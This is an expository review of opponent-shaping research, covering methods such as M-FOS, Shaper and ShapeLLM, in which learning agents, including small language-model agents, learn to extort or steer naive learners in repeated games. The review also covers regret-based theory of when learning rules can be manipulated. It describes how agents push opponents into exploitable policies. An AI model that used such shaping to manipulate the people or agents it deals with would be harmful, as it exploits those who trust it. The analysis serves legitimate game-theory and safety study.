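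The other player can't do better than accept these terms while the extortioner's strategy stays fixed, because cooperating less would lower its own payoff as well as the extortioner's. Its best chance of doing better is to make the extortioner change strategy, but Lu and colleagues note that it would have to know the extortioner can change.

An extortioner can take only a limited amount this way. If it returns cooperation no more than half the time, the other player gains nothing by cooperating. As the rate of return falls towards one half, the extortioner's payoff rises towards −0.5 and the other player's falls towards −2. No fixed strategy can earn more than −0.5 from a player that best-responds, because such a player never accepts less than the −2 it can guarantee itself.

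Testing M-FOS against the look-ahead best responder separates the two sources of gain, because this opponent sees M-FOS's next policy before replying and so can't be surprised by a sudden switch to defection. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against it, the same as the extortioner in the example, and the two players' possible payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. Lu and colleagues conclude that M-FOS had learned an approximation of extortion, and they believe it was the first learning algorithm to do so. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a spontaneous rediscovery of a strategy that theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years.

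Compared with mutual defection, M-FOS gained about 1.29 a round from the best responder, which made no mistakes, and 1.49 from the naive learner. The extra 0.20 is only a rough measure of what M-FOS gained from the naive learner's slow updates, because Lu and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each opponent and the naive learner had to be taught for a while before it was worth exploiting. The learner lost more from its slow updates than M-FOS gained. It got −2.14, which is up to 0.56 worse than the best responder's score of at most about −1.58.

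Most of the shaper's profit doesn't show that the learner made a mistake, but the learner's payoff falling below −2 does, because extortion can't push a best responder's payoff that low.

### Two ways of training, two different victims

A table in the appendix to Lu and colleagues' paper lists the results of the two training methods separately. Each row gives average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

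| M-FOS trained with | M-FOS against naive learner | Naive learner | M-FOS against LOLA | LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| **Genetic algorithm** | −0.745 | −1.69 | −0.73 | −2.09 |

The main table combines the naive learner's result from the first row with LOLA's from the second. Neither PPO nor the genetic algorithm produced a shaper that pushed both opponents below −2. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA cooperated. When it was trained with the genetic algorithm, the naive learner got −1.69, better than the −1.98 it would have got with another naive learner.

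Where M-FOS does exploit LOLA, the loss is large. Two LOLA agents average −1.09 in the same set-up, and LOLA scores a full point a round less against the genetically trained M-FOS. LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is badly wrong against M-FOS.

But the table also shows that the same shaping objective can harm or help a learner, depending on which policy the training algorithm finds. M-FOS was trained to maximize its own payoff in every case. It is safer to take the −2.14 and −2.09 as proof that harmful policies exist for these learners than as a forecast of how any long-horizon shaper will affect them.

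### Matching pennies and the Coin Game

In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 a round from the naive learner. LOLA won only 0.02 from the same kind of learner, because LOLA moved gradually towards the equilibrium. M-FOS kept pulling the learner's policy back and forth and stayed one step ahead of it.

The learner played poorly to lose 0.20, since it could have guaranteed itself 0 by choosing at random. It is harder to judge how much of that loss the shaper created. The learners started with randomly generated policies, which are already biased enough for a well-informed opponent to win about 0.35 a round at the outset. An opponent could collect a fair part of an average of 0.20 by exploiting that bias before the learner corrected it. The continued cycling is better evidence than the average payoff that the shaper created mistakes, because a learner left to correct its initial bias would give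 the shaper less and less to exploit.

The Coin Game result has a different problem. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a learner trained with PPO, which scored −24.62. When two PPO learners played each other, each scored 4.25. The learner facing M-FOS took more coins of its own colour as the episodes went on, which is the cooperative choice in this game. So M-FOS probably did influence what it learned.

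But Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found that an experienced shaper could hold back a beginner in the Coin Game just by reaching all the coins first. A learner that never gets to a coin loses points, but it hasn't learned a mistaken preference, because it has had nothing to learn from. They recommend checking that beginners can still learn when they play against an experienced agent that isn't a shaper. In their version of the game, they also gave each player a view of the grid centred on itself, which helped beginners pick up coins.

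Even with these changes, the game was a poor test. A shaper without memory earned 5.44 per episode, more than the 4.63 earned by Khan and colleagues' method. They attribute this to a quirk of the rules. When both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has probably just gone for the other's coin, so a shaper can detect a defection from the current position without memory.

### Shaper: one network with a longer memory

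Khan and colleagues' method, called Shaper, simplifies M-FOS for larger games, where M-FOS needs one network to play and another to set how the first plays in the next episode. Shaper uses a single recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one moment to the next. It keeps this memory through the whole run of episodes and their updates, whereas the other player's memory clears at the end of each episode. Shaper can therefore use both the moves of the current episode, which Khan and colleagues call history, and the changes across episodes, which they call context.

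The shaping agent was trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the network and moves it towards those that score well. The naive learners used PPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, each run had 100 episodes of 100 rounds, so the learner had plenty of time to react.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper | Prisoner's dilemma: learner | Matching pennies: shaper | Matching pennies: learner |
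|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Good Shepherd** | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Another naive learner** | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd, an earlier shaping method, keeps the same policy throughout a run and bases each move on the last round alone. It took a slightly larger share of the gains in the prisoner's dilemma, but the learner still did much better than −2. It won nothing in matching pennies, where the learner can protect itself against a fixed opponent by choosing at random. The learner fell below its security level only when the shaper could change its play during the run.

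Shaper's payoff of −0.1 is also well above −0.5, the most a player can get by extorting a best responder. For the payoffs to be this far apart, the learner must have cooperated while Shaper defected in at least 90% of rounds. Late reactions like those in the simplified example can't easily explain a loss that large, because a learner that kept correcting itself would spend about as much time recovering as losing, and its average would stay fairly close to −2.

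Khan and colleagues also tested whether Shaper detects when a learner stops learning. They froze the learner's policy after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy and averaged −0.8, while the learner got −2.0. When they cleared Shaper's memory between episodes, Shaper got −1.25 and the learner got −1.75. Once a learner has a policy that the shaper can exploit, the shaper can keep benefiting from it even if the learner stops updating.

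### ShapeLLM: the same idea with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. A language model can read its memory as text, so the shaper's prompt contains the rules, the outcome of the last round and a running count of each outcome. The naive learner's prompt contains only the rules and the last outcome. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each answers with a single letter that stands for an action.

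One training cycle consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updates with PPO after each episode, while the shaper updates only after all five, to maximize its total reward across them. The researchers ran each shaping experiment with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 more games. The results of those games describe the policies at the end of training, whereas Lu and colleagues' averages cover the whole learning history.

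The prisoner's dilemma here has different payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The third game is Chicken, in which each player can swerve or go straight. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, it gets 3 and the other gets 1.

| | Learner with another naive learner | Learner with the shaper | Shaper | Security level |
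|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 | 1 |
| **Matching pennies** | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ends up cooperating while the shaper defects in at least 96% of rounds. No fixed strategy could produce this result against a best responder. Under these payoffs, a shaper can earn at most about 3.67 if the other player earns at least 1, but this shaper earned 3.96. During training, it first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally let it decline until it almost always defected.

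It is odd that the learner didn't start defecting at that stage, since defecting would have raised its payoff from 0 to 1 in any round where the shaper defected. A likely reason is that it had almost stopped trying defection. PPO learns from the actions a policy takes, and a policy that nearly always cooperates produces few examples of defection. Similarly, in another of the paper's experiments, where the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both players started by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and some pairs kept doing so until the researchers added a reward for varying their actions. The same explanation might apply to Shaper's opponents, though Khan and colleagues don't report testing this.

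#### Is it only the extra information?

The shaper sees more than the learner does, so it might win just by being better informed. To check this, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where both still got 1.00, or in matching pennies, where both stayed close to 0.

In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to gain, scoring 2.60 to the other player's 1.38, but it already tended to go straight at the start of training while the other tended to swerve. The researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions, which changed that player's initial habits. The better-informed learner then scored 1.00 to the other player's 3.00. A shaper facing the opponent with the same new letters scored 2.99.

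This rules out information about the current episode as the explanation. The shaper also had a memory across episodes and a training objective that covered several of them. The better-informed learner had neither, so this doesn't show whether one or both mattered.

#### Does it depend on how the learner starts?

A language model's preference between two actions depends on the letters that stand for them. The researchers used this to create learners with different initial policies. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for pairs that gave roughly a 75%, 50% and 25% chance of taking the first action. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the first action is to cooperate, these learners scored 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. They scored between 1.00 and 1.05 in Chicken, and between −0.96 and −0.99 in matching pennies.

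The model behind the main result already cooperated often at the start, so the shaper could profit by keeping it from unlearning that habit, which is closer to preserving a weakness than creating one. The least cooperative learner is the most informative case because it began by cooperating only about a quarter of the time and had much less of a habit to preserve. It still ended up cooperating while the shaper did not in at least 97% of rounds. The shaper appears to have taught it to do this, and the paper reports that learners like it needed longer encouragement before the shaper could exploit them.

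In matching pennies, the most balanced learner wasn't perfectly random at the start. Its probability of playing heads ranged from 32% to 66%, depending on the previous outcome. An opponent that knew these probabilities could have won at most 0.36 a round. After training, the shaper won 0.99 a round, which is possible only if the learner's next move is almost completely predictable from the last round. More than half of the final loss must therefore come from changes to the learner's policy during training.

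With the original settings, the naive learners in matching pennies became predictable even without a shaper, drifting to deterministic strategies when they played each other. The researchers therefore cut the learning rate to a tenth and changed one other setting. They used the same new settings for the learners that faced the shaper and those in the baseline, so the comparison is fair. But a baseline payoff near 0 doesn't show that the baseline learners were unpredictable, since two predictable players can also break even if neither exploits the other. The prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem, because a learner that earns 1.00 against another defector has a policy that leaves almost nothing to exploit.

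How far these results generalise is uncertain. The experiments used one small model, single-letter replies and games with two actions. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, while the learners' settings stayed mostly the same. When the researchers put the payoffs in a table in the prompt, the shaper's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. The learner's payoff was still well below 1, but the change suggests that the near-total exploitation in the main result depends partly on the set-up.

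### Which losses are mistakes

The language-model learners fell well below their security levels in two games. They could have avoided this without knowing anything about the shaper, by always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and choosing at random in matching pennies. The same is true of the naive learners that lost to Shaper and, by a smaller margin, of the one that got −2.14 against M-FOS. All these learners departed from sensible play, whatever the cause.

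The Chicken result is different because the learner loses without making a mistake. It gets about 1 because it swerves and the shaper goes straight. Swerving guarantees at least 1, while going straight against a player that is certain to go straight gives −5, so the learner is at its security level and is playing a best response. It gets about one point less than its baseline of 2.00, but that baseline is an average of two outcomes. When two naive learners play, one always ends up swerving and getting 1 while the other gets 3, and which one swerves varies from run to run. The shaper ensures that the learner is always the one that swerves. A learner that accepts the smaller share from an extortioner isn't making a mistake either.

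Only the outcome in Chicken is an equilibrium, although the paper describes its shapers as guiding opponents towards "exploitable equilibria" in all three games. In the other two, the learner could earn more by changing its own play, which is why its policy is mistaken.

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −100, and the outcome depends heavily on who commits first. M-FOS earned 0.97 against a naive learner, which got −1.03, very close to the −1 that swerving guarantees. But M-FOS lost to LOLA, which usually went straight after its first update, by −0.94 to 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy instead of starting at random, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight at the other. Here the shapers made the serious mistake of going straight at a committed opponent, when the sensible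 response was to swerve.

Even when a learner's loss is a mistake, the fault behind it may have existed before the shaper arrived. In the clearest case, the language model that began by mostly defecting, the shaper seems to have given the learner a bad policy it wouldn't have had with another naive learner. But the learner already had the update rule that let this happen. The Cooperative AI Foundation article describes M-FOS as "exposing the vulnerability of these algorithms" and compares publishing it to disclosing a computer security flaw. It suggests training learning algorithms against M-FOS in advance as one defence, which makes sense only if the weakness is already there.

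## The view that the mistake was already in the learning rule

A learner's update rule determines what it will play after every possible history of a game. A shaper can't change that rule, only influence which history occurs. So if some history leads the learner to a bad policy, the rule would already have produced that policy from that history before the shaper made a move. On this view, the learner that began matching pennies at fifty-fifty had a sound policy but a faulty way of revising it, and the shaper exposed that fault.

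Stated so broadly, the argument would apply to anything that learns, because every learner's later behaviour depends on what has happened to it. The argument works only if some update rules can't be steered into error, so that a learner with a steerable rule could have had a better one. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, ask whether anyone can design learning algorithms that "do not get fooled because they learn from past actions", and for simple games the answer is yes, in a precise sense.

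### Regret, swap regret and the Stackelberg value

Work on this question calls the two players the optimizer and the learner. The optimizer knows how the learner learns and plans around it. In round t the optimizer plays aₜ and the learner plays bₜ, which earns the learner u(aₜ, bₜ) and the optimizer v(aₜ, bₜ). After T rounds, the learner's regret is

max over b of Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing action b in every round against the moves the optimizer made. Suppose that in ten rounds of matching pennies the optimizer shows heads seven times, and the learner, who wins when the coins differ, wins five rounds and loses five. Its total is 0. Showing tails every time would have earned 7 − 3 = 4, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero (or below) as play goes on, whatever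 the optimizer does.

Swap regret allows more alternatives. Let π be any list of substitutions that gives each action a replacement, which may be the action itself. Swap regret is

max over π of Σₜ u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

For example, a learner might choose among three actions, A, B and C, in each of four rounds. In each of the first two rounds, A yields 1, B yields 0 and C yields −2. In each of the last two, A yields 0, B yields 1 and C yields 2. If the learner plays A, A, B, B, its total is 4. Playing the same action in every round would have yielded at most 2, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. But replacing both Bs with C would have raised its total to 6, so its swap regret is 2.

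Many standard update rules choose actions based on the total payoff each would have earned so far. U(b, t) is this total for action b after t rounds. Over T rounds, a learner is mean-based if it plays b with probability at most γ whenever U(b, t) is more than γT below some other action's total, where γ is a small number that shrinks as T grows. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, the learner plays an action at most 5% of the time while that action is more than 50 points behind another. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are common versions of EXP3, a related rule for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took.

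The optimizer's benchmark is the Stackelberg value,

S = max over α, and over b in BR(α), of v(α, b),

where α is a mixture of the optimizer's actions and BR(α) is the set of the learner's best responses to it. If the learner is indifferent between several, the definition picks the one the optimizer likes best. In ShapeLLM's version of Chicken, a player who commits to going straight makes swerving the other's best response and gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. So S is 3, and the shaper's average of 2.98 was about what plain commitment would have earned it.

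### What the optimizer can gain

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* proves that the optimizer can secure nearly S by playing the same mixture in every round. This mixture is the Stackelberg mixture, adjusted slightly so that the reply the optimizer wants is the learner's only best response by some small margin. Every round in which the learner plays anything else adds at least that margin to its regret, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always equals or beats.

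The learner makes no lasting mistake here, since it ends up best-responding to a fixed strategy. The guarantee requires the optimizer to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that without this knowledge, no optimizer can reach S against every no-regret learner. The guarantee can also fail when there are two learners. In an example from *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022), two learners are rewarded only for matching each other, and they settle permanently on the choice that gives the optimizer 0, although the other choice would give it 1.

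Earning more than S is harder. A no-regret learner earns in the long run at least what its best fixed action would have earned against the optimizer's overall mix of moves. By the minimax theorem, that is at least the learner's security level. In a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer therefore can't average more than the value of the game, which here equals S.

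Half of this argument holds in any game. A no-regret learner's long-run average payoff can't stay below its security level, so every learner that fell below that level against a shaper had substantial regret over that play.

The next result is that an optimizer can't average more than S against a learner without swap regret, in any two-player game with finitely many actions. Over the rounds in which the learner played some action b, the optimizer played some average mix of moves. If another reply to that mix were clearly better than b, the learner could have gained by substituting it, and would have swap regret. So b must be close to a best response, and in those rounds the optimizer earned about what it would have earned by committing to the mix in public, which is at most S. The same bound holds for each of the learner's other actions, and so for the overall average.

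If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret also guarantees no swap regret. The learner could have always played the first action, always played the second, or exchanged the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those gains much, exchanging doesn't either.

### Three actions and a thousand rounds

The protection can fail with three actions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* uses the following game, where the optimizer's payoff is listed first and ε is a small positive number.

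| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would give it 2, but it can't achieve this by commitment. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom exactly half the time, Right is a best response, but the optimizer's payoffs of 2 and −2 average to 0. If it plays Top more than half the time, it averages less than 0 until it plays Top so often that the learner prefers Left, which gives the optimizer 0. So S is 0.

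Now let ε = 0.1, and let the learner play whichever action has the highest running total. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows how much each of the learner's actions would have earned so far.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| **550** | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| **1,000** | −450 | 0 | 0 | end of play |

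During the first 500 rounds the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left starts losing a point a round, but its lead of 50 points keeps the learner playing it for another 50 rounds. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds. Mid would now earn the learner 1 point a round and Right earns it 0, but Mid's losses from the first half keep its total below Right's until the last round. The optimizer collects 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. A true mean-based learner switches gradually, which slightly reduces the optimizer's total. In the paper's version, ε shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the average approaches 1.

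The learner won 50 points from Left, lost them again, and then earned nothing, so its own total is 0. That equals its security level, since Right guarantees 0. No fixed action would have earned more, so its regret is also 0. Its swap regret is 450, because replacing every Right with Mid would have earned a point in each of those rounds.

This is opponent shaping, although the paper doesn't use the term. The optimizer spends half the game on moves that earn it nothing and serve only to give Mid a bad record. The paper treats the learner's running totals as a position that the optimizer steers from round to round, which makes finding the best exploitation a control theory problem. It leaves that problem open.

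### Rules that resist steering

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review by Hartline (2026), explains why a learner without swap regret escapes the trap. The learner keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it plays that action. When it switches to Right, the record for Right is almost empty, so a few rounds of Bottom are enough to show that Mid would do better. It then moves to Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2.

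In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a general method for building such a learner. The learner runs one ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action, and each algorithm is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays its action. In every round, each algorithm recommends a mixture of actions. The learner then finds action probabilities that stay the same if it uses them to pick an algorithm and follows that algorithm's recommendation. Each algorithm learns from the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability of its own action.

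Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if there is some game in which an optimizer can keep earning more than S by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. Low swap regret prevents this, and Mansour and colleagues prove that it is also necessary. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some series of payoffs, they can construct a game in which the optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg total.

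This is the best evidence for the view that the mistake was already in the learning rule. In simple games, it separates learning algorithms that an optimizer can manipulate from those it can't, by a property of the algorithm that doesn't depend on the opponent. Anyone could measure this property before the learner met a shaper.

But this protection can take many rounds to take effect. In another of Hartline's examples, the optimizer gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. Against Up, the learner gets 0 from Left and ε from Right, so S is 0. If ε is 0.01 and the learner plays Left half the time, it loses only 0.005 a round while the optimizer averages 0.5. For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the review's bound on swap regret falls to 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds. The optimizer's gain can be a hundred times the learner's loss, so the gain is a poor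 measure of how badly the learner is playing.

### Selling to a learning buyer

The study of manipulation began with an auction. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item to the same buyer in every round. In its example, the item's value to the buyer is random in each round, with a 50% chance of being 0.25, a 25% chance of being 0.5 and a 25% chance of being 1. Only the buyer knows the value in each round. With a single fixed price, the seller can earn at most 0.25 a round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

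Suppose instead that for the first 600 rounds the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1, and after that charges 1 for it. The buyer uses a mean-based rule with a separate running total for each value.

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer always bids.
- When it is worth 0.5, each free round adds 0.5 to the total for bidding and each charged round takes 0.5 away. The total stays positive until the very end, so the buyer keeps paying twice what the item is worth.
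- When it is worth 0.25, charged rounds cost 0.75 each, three times what free rounds added. The buyer gives up after 200 of them.

The seller collects 1 in each of those 200 rounds and in about half of the last 400, for a total of about 400. With a more elaborate menu of bids, it can take almost the entire value of the items, nearly 600. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers at once.

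A buyer who refuses to bid above the item's value does better but can still be exploited. Against such a buyer, Braverman and colleagues' seller lowers its minimum price partway through and earns an average of about 0.29 a round. The buyer who values the item most keeps paying the old price because the higher bid has earned more so far.

The example also shows why low swap regret is not enough to protect a learner that has private information. With only two possible bids, this buyer has essentially no swap regret for any of the three values taken separately, yet the seller earns a third more than the best fixed price would bring. The buyer fails to use its experience with one value when it has another. By round 800 it has learned not to bid when the item is worth 0.25, and it would gain by doing the same when the item is worth 0.5. Braverman and colleagues' improved buyer compares across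 values in this way, and against it the seller can't beat the best fixed price by more than a vanishing amount.

Games like this, in which a player has private information, are called Bayesian games. Mansour and colleagues define a stricter measure for them, polytope swap regret, and prove that keeping it low is enough to protect a learner from exploitation. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that, under a mild condition on the game, an optimizer can exploit any algorithm that learns from rewards alone and doesn't keep this measure low. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show that, for a wider class of games, keeping a measure called profile swap regret low is both necessary and sufficient for protection. The repeated games in shaping experiments, where each player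 makes many moves and can react to earlier ones, are closer to this wider class than to games described by a single payoff matrix.

### The language-model learner in matching pennies

The theory clearly applies to one result from the last section, ShapeLLM's matching pennies, where the learner averaged −0.99 a round after training. The shaper played heads and tails about equally often, so always playing either one against those moves would have earned the learner about 0. The learner's regret over those games was therefore about 0.99 a round, nearly the largest possible against an opponent that splits its moves evenly.

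Matching pennies is constant-sum and gives the learner two actions, and either condition alone protects a no-regret learner in the long run. The short horizon explains only part of the loss. Over 100 rounds, the length of one ShapeLLM training cycle, Hartline's bound for multiplicative weights limits regret to about 0.33 a round. The language-model learner's result of −0.99 was three times worse. The comparison is rough, because the bound covers a learner while it adapts and the −0.99 comes from games played after training. Still, multiplicative weights, a decades-old rule that uses only the running totals for heads and tails, would have been much safer.

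The learner in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma also fell far below its security level, so its regret was large. In both games the learner lacked a basic protection that simple algorithms have, and it seems fair to call that a fault in how it learned.

### Regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted

The prisoner's dilemma also shows a flaw in regret as a general test. With the payoffs Foerster and colleagues use, cooperating earns a player 1 point less than defecting, whatever the other player does in that round, so a learner's regret per round equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that always cooperates earns about a point more per round than one that always defects, yet it has a regret of 1 per round while the defector has almost none.

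Regret gets this backwards because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. It compares the cooperator's result with the 0 it could have had by defecting against an endless series of cooperative moves, although tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. As Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe this comparison in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the opponent reacts to what the player really did while the player secretly does something else. They also point out that a learner can keep its regret low by finding an action that provokes the opponent into making every action equally bad. Such a learner has learned only "how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the alternative actions it is compared with.

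Given the two players' average payoffs in the M-FOS results, the naive learner that got −2.14 must have cooperated in about 95% of rounds. The look-ahead best responder must have cooperated in at least about 86%, since it can't have earned less than −2. Ordinary regret is therefore about as high for the player that made no mistake as for the one that did.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. If uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is the learner's payoff in round t after it has played x₁ to xₜ, and the opponent has reacted to those moves, policy regret is

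max over y of Σₜ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σₜ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

The first sum now accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played y throughout. Against tit-for-tat, the steady cooperator has no policy regret and the steady defector has about 1 a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The cooperator is a counterexample because it has ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. The naive learner that met M-FOS also has policy regret, because it earned less than always defecting would have guaranteed.

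Whether the ShapeLLM learner's −0.99 in matching pennies counts as a mistake still depends on the alternatives it is compared with. A shaper that can adapt would soon match a learner that always shows heads or always shows tails, so the learner has nothing to regret compared with those two options. Its result looks like a mistake only if the alternatives include tossing a coin. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) makes the general point for zero-sum games that if the opponent always plays the most damaging reply to the learner's current policy, minimising policy regret leads to the equilibrium policy.

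However, Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Every learner plays some opening action with positive probability, and an opponent can punish that opening for the rest of the game while leaving every other opening unpunished. A learner that opens with that action loses in every later round whatever it does, yet its ordinary regret is still zero. If an update rule is defective whenever some opponent could leave the learner much worse off than a fixed alternative would have, then every possible rule is defective.

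Learners can do better if the opponent has a short memory. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory, so that most of the block reflects how the opponent responds to that action alone. Over T rounds, policy regret per round then falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the idea to history-dependent policies, which are closer to what shaped learners use. But it assumes that the opponent reacts by a fixed rule to the learner's last few policies, whereas a shaper such as Khan and colleagues' carries its memory through the whole run.

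### Does a fault that needs a trigger count?

The optimizer in the three-action game never reacts to the learner. It plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. A market that changed once, halfway through, would produce the same payoffs, and the learner would lose the same 450 points. Mansour and colleagues' proof also starts from a fixed list of payoffs, with no opponent. So these learners can make the mistake without a shaper. A shaper makes the damaging sequence likely and gains from it, but a tester could find the same weakness with a prepared list of payoffs.

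It is less clear whether this is a fault. Hartline notes that always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far is the optimal rule if each round's payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. A learner in such a world is right to trust a long record over a few bad rounds. Braverman and colleagues similarly argue that their buyer's behaviour looks irrational only to someone who knows the seller's plan, because the buyer cannot know whether the first high prices are "the new norm and not an anomaly".

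One reply is that the learner could have used a rule with low swap regret, which also does well when nothing changes. Such a rule is slower. By Hartline's bounds, a learner with three actions needs about three times as many rounds to get the same guarantee as it would for ordinary regret. That is a small delay for the added protection, so in games this small it seems fair to call the learner's original rule defective.

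This view is much weaker for the learners in most shaping experiments, which choose policies for a repeated game. If they minimize regret over single-round actions, they have to give up cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They could treat whole policies as their actions instead, but even the simple five-parameter policies include 32 that never randomize. With 32 options and the 100 updates of an M-FOS run, the bound on swap regret is about twice the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Policies that respond to longer histories are far more numerous. No one can fault a learner for lacking a guarantee that would become useful only after the game had ended, although it might still be able to take simpler precautions, such as never accepting less than its security level for long.

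A rule that can't be manipulated may still be a poor choice for the learner, because manipulability is defined by how much the optimizer earns. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that when both players use rules with low swap regret, at least one of them would earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy in almost every game without an equilibrium in fixed actions. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception. In some games, a player facing an opponent with low swap regret can also gain by falling back to an ordinary no-regret rule, and never loses by doing so.

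Even where the rule is clearly at fault, the learner's bad policy may not have been there from the start. In the three-action game, the learner begins with all its totals at zero and no preference for Right. If the optimizer had played Top throughout, the learner would have stayed with Left, its best response to Top. Its update rule was open to manipulation before the first round, but it learned to play Right against Bottom because of the moves the optimizer chose.

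## The view that shaping can leave the learner better off

Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, and each scores about a point a round less than it would under mutual cooperation. Both would gain if one taught the other to cooperate, but neither tries, because each treats the other as fixed. On the most favourable view of shaping, this is the error that matters. Naive learners make it without a shaper, and a shaper can remove it, because a player that considers how the other learns has a reason to make cooperation worth learning.

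Lu and colleagues paired a naive learner with several partners in the prisoner's dilemma, and the results partly support this view. One partner, M-MAML, was a method they devised for comparison. It chooses its starting policy for the effect on the learner's next hundred updates, but after that it takes ordinary gradient steps. Most of the starting policies it chose were close to tit-for-tat.

| Partner | Naive learner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
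|---|---|---|
| **Another naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA** | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| **M-MAML** | −1.28 | −1.25 |
| **M-FOS** | −2.14 | −0.51 |

LOLA and M-MAML both left the learner better off, and M-MAML barely exploited the learner. M-FOS, which can switch to a completely different policy after every episode, left the learner worse off. It also earned by far the most, so someone who cared only about the shaper's payoff would choose it.

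### Getting a learner to hunt stag

The view is most convincing when both players want the same outcome. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* uses a version in which each gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but the players can easily get stuck in the worse one.

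Pairs of naive language-model learners averaged 1.30 each, because nine out of ten runs ended with both hunting hare. The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper trained by ShapeLLM, the same method that produced the exploitative results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In all five runs with the shaper, both players ended up hunting stag, and each averaged 3.96.

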